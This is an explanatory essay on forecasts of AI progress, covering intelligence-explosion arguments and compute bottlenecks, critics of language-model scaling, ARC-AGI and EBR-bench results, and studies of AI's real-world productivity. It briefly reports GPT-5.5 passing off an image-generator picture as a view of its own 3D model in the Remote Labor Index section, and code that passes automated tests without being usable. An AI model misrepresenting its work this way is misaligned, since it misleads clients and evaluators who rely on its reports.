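The estimates differ so much partly because researchers disagree about how fast AI software improves. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues collect published estimates in which the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 1.5 to 10 a year. If research effort triples each year, as they assume, a factor of 3 gives r = 1, the threshold between fizzle and explosion. A factor of 1.5 gives r = 0.37, which implies a fizzle, while a factor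 of 10 gives r = 2.1, which implies an explosion.

Most of these estimates also concern the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running one, and either cost can fall without the other. A figure such as 1.2 therefore doesn't show that the true value is safely above or below the threshold.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection to the argument is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, because testing means training models. A company that doubles its AI researchers overnight does not double its chips, so the new researchers may spend their time waiting. Epoch AI also raises this objection, and points out that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates. One explanation is that new hardware allows researchers to explore more demanding ideas.

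In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill show how much the need for computing power could matter. In one calculation, they give computing power about two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. Doubling labour alone then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase, which divides the effective r by three. To sustain an explosion, r would then have to exceed 3, well above their range of 1.2 to 1.9. With rough figures for a leading laboratory, r is just under 1 even when chips and labour grow together, and about 0.3 when only labour grows.

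That calculation assumes that extra labour always helps, though by less and less. Economists often use a stricter formula in which the scarce input sets a ceiling. The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other, and the further it is below zero, the lower the ceiling. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that with ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. If labour and chips have equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 at −0.2, 4 at −0.5 and 2 at −1. A thirtyfold speed-up would fit a year of progress into twelve days, while a twofold one would be a fairly modest change. People who agree that chips are a bottleneck can therefore still expect very different speed-ups, depending on the value of ρ they assume.

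In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how the mix of staff and chips at four leading AI companies responded to changes in relative prices from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, chips and labour replace each other easily, and an intelligence explosion looks possible. Their alternative model accounts for frontier experiments getting bigger as AI models do. In that model, chips and labour hardly replace each other, and extra researchers are nearly useless without extra chips. The same data support both models, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

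The case for AI speeding up its own development depends on whether small experiments can reveal what works at large scale. Josephson reports that research at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A commenter under *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* on LessWrong disagrees. The three largest advances in the study were the transformer (the design behind today's language models), mixture of experts (which runs only part of a model for each token) and multi-query attention (which makes a model cheaper to run). According to the commenter, researchers found all three with experiments that would take about an hour on a single modern chip, roughly ten million times less compute than a current frontier training run.

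The commenter is right that an improvement can grow with scale and still show up in a small test. But a laboratory would have to pick the small experiments that matter out of thousands in advance, which is harder than identifying them in hindsight. Nobody has published a good test of how often small results carry over to larger scales.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them each year. This helps if experiments can stay the same size, but not if they have to grow as frontier models do.

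Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the amount of training compute. In that case, capability would stop rising if companies stopped adding chips. They add that past data may exaggerate this dependence on compute, because companies expected to have more chips every year and so looked for methods that suit large scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have much more reason to look for methods that work well with the chips they have.

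### Better choice of experiments

The argument for a fast takeoff also relies on research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. If one experiment in twenty leads to a lasting improvement, researchers with better judgement might raise this to one in five and make four times as much progress with the same chips. AI systems that only write code faster would not raise this success rate, which is why *AI 2027* treats the coder and the researcher as separate milestones.

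Evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies. In one, experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. The other examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. They also report Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models. Those decisions were about next steps in an existing project. Choosing them well is useful, but it is a smaller skill than deciding what to work on.

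The gains from better taste are also limited. In the example above, an AI that never chose badly would make twenty times as much progress, and could then improve further only by thinking of better experiments. It would still have to wait for results. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, though developers can partly get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining. AI Futures Project has since changed its model so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

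### Before AI does all the research

The calculation with r assumes full automation. Until then, the tasks that people still have to do can delay the rest of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the usual formula leaves out this bottleneck because it treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Taken literally, the formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

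His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much AI research each chip delivers on those tasks. He computes a return like r for each and shows that an explosion requires both returns to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck. With his parameter values, unlimited AI labour raises research output about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

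Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizons to estimate the capability return at 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22). For efficiency, his estimate is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. That share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Better data on efficiency would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on everything else combined.

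His model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so the 49% is best read as the chance of an explosion if the main objection is wrong.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration now, without waiting for full automation. They follow one improvement around the loop. Better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better software. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The loop sustains an acceleration, with human labour and chips held fixed, if

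(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software) > 1.

The return to research is the same ratio as r. They set it to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both seemed to triple each year. For the last term, they use Epoch AI's data on compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which give about 6.5 when capability is defined as e raised to the power of the ECI score. The middle term then has to be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

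Nobody has measured the middle term directly. The paper's rough check uses the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. AI gave engineers no clear speed-up at the start of that period, but by April 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that it gave them a fourfold one. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The paper concludes that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seemed to be getting stronger.

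The 9% is probably too high. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and when METR surveyed technical workers more widely, they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain is only 4% per point, and human labour is only part of research effort. On the other hand, the figure for the latest points may be higher than the average over all 16. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate listed, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to between 7% and 8%, so the 9% would exceed it, if accurate.

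The conclusion is therefore reasonable for the period studied, but it provides little evidence about the next year or two. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calibration as a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots picking apples, which quickly take the fruit they can reach. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how an acceleration can also stop when AI improves only one part of a system. If two processes each use half of a laboratory's compute and AI makes one ten times as efficient, the whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvement to that process cannot bring the total above 2.

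Revenue could keep the loop going even if better software alone would not. Better AI brings in money that pays for more chips and data, easing the shortage of compute for experiments. Epoch AI thinks accelerating growth is likely if AI automates research while companies also keep adding chips. But this loop is slower than one driven by software alone, because chips and data centres take time to build.

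Even a loop that sustains itself might speed up only part of AI. The abilities that improve algorithms are mostly ones whose results a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI's progress in AI research could then keep accelerating while its progress in most other work stayed slow.

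## The case that current methods will run into limits

AI researchers who work ten times as fast will still get stuck if they are improving the wrong kind of system. Several well-known people in the field think large language models lack something that more compute will not add. Most of them accept that larger models get better scores, but they object that a model acquires nearly all its abilities before release and then stops learning, whereas a person who starts an unfamiliar job is bad at it for a week and much better after six months. On this view, larger training runs give a model more abilities at release but barely improve its capacity to learn new ones afterward.

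### Six critics and what each thinks is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a model of the world. A person carrying a full cup can foresee what will happen if they tilt it, and LeCun doubts that a system can learn this from predicting words. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed training systems on video and other sensory data to predict the gist of what happens next, and having them plan by predicting the results of possible actions. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems as a replacement for language models.

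Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks generalise unreliably. In one of his examples, from the 1990s, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, because it had never seen a 1 in the last place. Marcus argues that today's models have the same weakness, hidden by far more training data, and that combining networks with explicit symbols and rules would fix it. The title of his 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, has been a poor forecast, but a network can improve enormously and still fail unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data.

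Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay that believers in scaling often quote. He objects to where language models get their knowledge, not to their use of computing power. They learn from what people have written, and he wants agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In a 2026 podcast episode, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, also call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it needs constant correction. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way.

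Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. For some years a company could get a better model by buying more chips. He thinks the next large gains will need new ideas, though he didn't predict that progress would halt.

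Andrej Karpathy had told Patel a month earlier that AGI was still a decade away. "The problems are tractable, but they're still difficult," he said. He had in mind many unsolved problems with agents, including their inability to remember what a user had told them. The coding agents that impressed him that December arrived much sooner than a decade of slow progress would suggest, though they don't strictly contradict his forecast, because programming is only one kind of work.

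In June 2025 Patel wrote that continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience, was a huge bottleneck. He rejected a stronger form of Mollick's claim, that today's systems would transform the economy more than the internet did even if all progress stopped. He argued that stodgy managers were not the reason large companies were holding back. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast and found it hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of the models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

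Patel has since moved his forecast to an earlier date. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, counts him among the people who did so after METR estimated in November 2026 that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress inside Anthropic.

LeCun, Marcus and Sutton want a different kind of system. Sutskever, Karpathy and Patel think something is missing but expect the field to find it, so they disagree with the optimists about timing. A new language model that does well would be stronger evidence against the first group's view than against the second's.

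### Learning after training

Patel explains the problem by comparing a language model in each new conversation to a student who has never held a saxophone. A student normally learns by playing, hearing what went wrong and trying again. In Patel's example, the teacher instead sends each student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next beginner. However good the instructions become, nobody will learn to play that way.

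A model adapts within a conversation because it can draw on everything in its context, the text it takes into account at one time. But when the context fills up, the software has to compact it by replacing older material with a summary. An agent can also write notes to a file and read them later. Neither method changes the model's weights.

Changing the weights during use would be closer to what people do, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton thinks this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and Javed work on. The algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used parts of the network so that the network always has room to learn. It is not yet known whether this works in something as large as a frontier model.

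If these critics are right, an agent will be about as good on its hundredth day in a job as on its first, until its developer releases a new model. People who expect continued progress disagree. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Both have a stake in the answer, and "satisfying" is too vague for anyone to check whether the prediction came true. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz, who has no such stake, also finds many of Patel's reasons for doubt too pessimistic.

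Frequent retraining could hide much of the problem. A company that releases a model every few months can collect the mistakes its customers saw and train the next model to avoid them. This works for mistakes that many customers see, but it doesn't teach a model how a particular office likes its reports.

### How much practice each skill takes

Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks today's models are more extreme versions of the first.

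Language models train on far more text than people encounter. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day reaches about 220 million by the age of twenty. Chinchilla, a small model by present standards, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is nearly 5,000 times as many. LeCun objects to counting only words. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. If he is right, children may need a different kind of data than models rather than less of it. That would support his plan to train on video and weaken Sutskever's claim that models generalise worse than people.

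Patel points out that the laboratories are paying a supply chain of companies to build practice environments where models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argues that this approach would be "doomed" if a human-like learner were close, because such a system could learn Excel at work.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. A company that expects to have a better learner in three years still wants something to sell in the meantime. Slow learning also matters less for models, because every copy has whatever the developer taught the model. If a model needs a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn tax law, the training cost per copy is still small when a hundred thousand copies do tax work. Patel knows this, and the *Dwarkesh Podcast* site lists his essay on how everyone overlooks the collective advantages AIs will have.

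The argument is testable. If it is right, models should be strong wherever a company has built practice material and noticeably weaker at neighbouring tasks where nobody has, and larger models should not close the gap. People who believe in current methods expect the gap to shrink, because they think training on many tasks makes each new one easier to learn.

### Tasks with no automatic check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A computer can quickly score a program or an answer to a mathematics problem, but not a marketing plan.

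Even a perfect check provides little information. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, each attempt provides 0.08 bits on average, although the model may have written thousands of tokens. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Karpathy has complained that training on pass-or-fail results also rewards every step in a successful attempt, including wrong turns.

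Longer tasks are harder to train on. A developer can repeat a one-minute attempt thousands of times a day, but can't do the same with a project whose result depends on how customers react next quarter. Critics therefore predict that progress will stay concentrated in programming, mathematics and other fields where results can be checked quickly. Those who expect current methods to keep working reply that planning and noticing one's own mistakes are useful in every field, so training on checkable tasks should also help with tasks that are hard to check. They also expect models to grade work that no simple program can.

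The evidence so far partly fits what the critics predict. Models have solved open mathematical problems, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the organisation's own tasks. A gap at one date is only weak evidence for the critics, because people who expect larger gains also expect AI to improve first in fields where answers can be checked. They would be wrong if the gap stayed as wide for years.

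### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The best-known test of these doubts is a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the series, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, so its puzzles require almost no prior knowledge.

In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help. Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more computation.

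ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that often combine several rules. Leading models scored about 3% that May. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026. OpenAI reported a score of 95% for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player must explore, work out how the objects behave, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for skill at puzzles. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize also counts actions, so a player who tries everything in turn scores poorly.

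Models can play these games in two kinds of harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other kind uses the developer's own context management for the model, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long sessions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's own measurement of how much the choice of harness mattered for one of its earlier models.

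| Model | Date | Standard harness | Developer's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score at release | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% score to claim that the model "saturates" the test. Scores from the standard harness are the fair way to compare companies' models, and the best of these rose from 0.5% to 62.7% within six months. The higher score is still informative. Astra scored 96.7% in the developer's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort, so most of its failures in the standard harness seem to come from losing track of its own earlier work. Human players remember their reasoning between moves, though ARC Prize believes that a future AGI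 should be able to manage with notes alone.

The results also count against the argument about practice. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than a person, even in games they solved. With the developer's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This shows that a model with enough background can work out an unfamiliar game quickly. It doesn't show that Astra learns from less data overall, because Astra had far more experience of games and puzzles before the test than any person has.

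### Learning a board game by playing it

An ARC-AGI-3 game is short, so a good score is weak evidence of whether a model improves over weeks of practice. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test this more directly. In the launch report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because it needs very little spatial reasoning and models were unlikely to have memorised it. The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours and offer 21 objectives. A model plays these days 10 or 30 times. It has the rulebook, can keep notes, and is told that only the last fifth of its playthroughs count.

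In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not visibly improve with practice. Their scores were about as low at the end as at the beginning, and stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert player completes. Newer models beat older ones only because they started with higher scores.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not learn to limit fatigue as well as the expert did. In this game, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and could play about 15 rounds a day. The two models lost 2.1 cards a round, which left them fewer than 8 rounds, while random play loses 3.5. They also kept choosing similar decks, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. When Epoch AI gave the models an expert's strategic advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A more detailed guide later helped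 them more.

This changed within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, as it stood in December 2026, reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have beaten the median human on average and occasionally matched the best. For comparison, Epoch AI paid 13 people to learn the game under similar conditions, for up to 60 hours each, and the best of them reached all 21 objectives.

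Some of that came from one overpowered card. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen found that Astra exploited it to get a perfect score in over half its attempts. The best human player had exploited it too, and earlier models had played the card without finding this use for it. Epoch AI considers the trick legitimate but has banned the card because it lets a player skip most of the skills the test is meant to measure.

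A model can also score high because it was already good at such games. To separate learning from prior skill, Epoch AI compares a model's results after ten playthroughs with its results after only two. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. These gains are better evidence against the critics than Astra's total because they measure improvement, but they are modest. Epoch AI stopped running 18 playthroughs because they added little, whereas a person may need dozens to master the game and keeps improving throughout.

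Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch AI hired, thought the July version of the test was "under-eliciting" the models' abilities, and suggested changes such as making models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI agrees that the test probably misses the upper bound of what models can learn, but declined most of the changes because it wants to see how well models manage without help. Some of the early failure may therefore have been due to poor note-keeping. EBR-bench doesn't update the models' weights, so it can't show whether the kind of learning that Sutton wants is close.

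### Passing a test without the ability

Anyone who took a low score on ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 or the first EBR-bench as proof of a fundamental limit was wrong, and for the last two benchmarks this became clear within months. Critics who say a failure will last need a better reason than the fact that models fail now.

Skeptics can fairly reply that developers can train for a test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder compares the model's gain on that test with its result on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 and statistically tied with two other models. In a game built from common mechanics, its output included the hidden rules before it had made a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says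 this pattern, which Marcus would also expect, fits training on puzzles of the same genre, although Witness can't reveal what data Anthropic used.

ARC Prize considers Astra a step change but does not call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. For its next benchmarks, ARC Prize is considering testing recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which most people can't do. Chollet's series set out to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, but such tasks are getting hard to find, at least among short puzzles.

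Optimists could also accept the critics' diagnosis but deny that it matters much. In a November 2026 interview, Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If he is right, an AI that never learned on the job could help researchers discover how to build one that does. But it would need good research taste, which people mostly seem to acquire through years of running experiments and seeing which ones fail.

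## The case that real-world effects lag far behind test scores

Some people accept that models will keep improving but doubt that the economy will change nearly as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton University researchers, named this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations need that long to change how they work. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the term does not imply that AI is a minor invention.

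### Four stages at different speeds

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) divides the path from AI research to real-world effects into four stages. First, researchers improve the models. Second, companies turn the models into products, such as coding agents. Third, early users learn what the products are good for. Programmers, for instance, found that "vibe coding", or letting a model write software with little supervision, was a poor way to build software that customers depend on. Fourth, organisations restructure around the technology. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

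His main example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric generator and changed nothing else were disappointed. They took about 40 years to learn that electricity could carry power anywhere in the building, which let them arrange the whole factory around an assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently.

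The example shows how a long delay can happen, but not that AI will take as long. A factory owner had to pay for new machines and often a new building, whereas a company can start using a new model the day it comes out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached almost 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan could reply that these people are early users and that the slow stage is still ahead. That reply is consistent, but it means quick uptake can never be evidence against his view. Stronger evidence would be, say, large companies reorganising around AI within five years.

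Narayanan divides programming into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. He estimates that writing and debugging was only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, each project would take two thirds as long, so a programmer could finish at most 50% more projects. If AI made that third ten times as fast, the gain would be 43%. The 50% ceiling holds only while AI doesn't change the rest of the job, and he says it hasn't so far.

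### Developers working with and without AI

METR ran the best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

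Experts were no better at predicting the result. Economists had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%, according to the trial's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The trial was small and its tools are long out of date, so it is poor evidence of how AI affects programmers now. But it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own gains.

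In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed over 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who participated, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

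Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two. If the developer submits only the eight, the measured saving is 10%, but the true saving across all ten is 26%. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

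METR therefore thinks the true gains were probably larger than the raw figures. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as bringing "material acceleration". An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% overall in the raw data, but deliberately uses assumptions that favour a higher estimate.

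One weakness in the argument for a larger gain is that developers held back tasks because they expected AI to help a lot, and in the first trial such expectations were wrong. Still, developers are unlikely to be wrong about a difference as large as 2 hours versus 20. AI probably did speed up these developers by late 2025, but nobody knows by how much. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Assigning developers this way would stop them from holding back individual tasks, but might discourage even more of them from taking part.

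### Code that passes the tests

A model can also score well on a benchmark without being good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The model changes a project's code to solve a problem, and an automated grader tests the result. In real life, the change would arrive as a pull request, a proposal that a maintainer can accept, reject or send back.

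For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

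After this adjustment, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader. The maintainer scores also seemed to rise more slowly, by 9.6 points less a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference in pace fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The study therefore shows that the automated scores overstated how often the code was usable, but not that the overstatement was growing.

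Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code did not properly solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would once have failed the tests passed and had only poor style or similar faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code. Poor style and similar faults are easier to fix, and METR expects better instructions to remove many of them. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again.

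The study also has limits in the other direction, which may have made the AI's code easier to accept. The human-written changes were only about 17 lines long on average, and a larger change gives a reviewer more to object to. The maintainers also ignored whether the AI had written proper tests of its own. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the rate of about half may no longer hold.

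### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on many kinds of paid work, including architecture, video, audio, data analysis and product design. Its 240 projects span 23 fields and took professionals over 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000. The average project is therefore worth $600 and took over 25 hours. In one project, a client wants a new 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone.

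In the Remote Labor Index, an AI agent gets a client's brief and files and produces the finished work, which human judges compare with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results from July 2026.

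| Model | Automation rate, human judges | Automation rate, AI judge | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | – | $150 |

The best score rose from 6 projects to 38 in less than a year, but not all of this gain came from better models. The Center for AI Safety also moved to stronger scaffolds, which provide over 30 professional applications and allow up to 24 hours for each project. It added a second agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would, until the first agent has fixed the faults or the budget runs out. A real customer could use the same setup, so the improvement is real, but the two scores come from different conditions.

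The AI judge in the table shows that automated scoring can overstate how well new models perform. The Center for AI Safety had calibrated the judge on older models, where its scores agreed with people's. It scored GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 two to three times too high, although it ranked the models nearly correctly. A good judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, which today's agents do poorly. GPT-5.5, for example, passed off a picture from an image generator as a view of its 3D model of a bathroom, but anyone who opened the actual model could see that it was malformed.

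RLI also shows a limit of time horizons. A horizon only makes sense if models succeed less often on work that takes people longer, and RLI's projects show no such decline. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The claim that AI can now do ten-hour tasks may be accurate for software but mean little for the rest of the freelance market.

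Even a perfect RLI score would not show that AI can do a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that RLI projects are well defined and mostly self-contained. Someone has already talked to the client, settled what to make and collected the files.

### Why good scores do not become finished work

Missing context explains part of the gap. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, covers 44 occupations, and experts compare the work of models and professionals without knowing which is which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to human performance. At about the same time, the best agent scored 2.5% on RLI. The two tests cover different kinds of work, and GDPval also gives the model a clear brief and all the material it needs. Models did worse in occupations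 where people have to work out what a client really wants or build relationships over time.

Mollick argued in One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* that GDPval measures tasks, while a job contains many of them. An AI that takes over some of a professor's research still leaves the professor with teaching, meetings and annual reports. But a single task can be very valuable. Mollick gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an economics paper and its data, and the model reproduced the findings without further help, which would have taken a person many hours.

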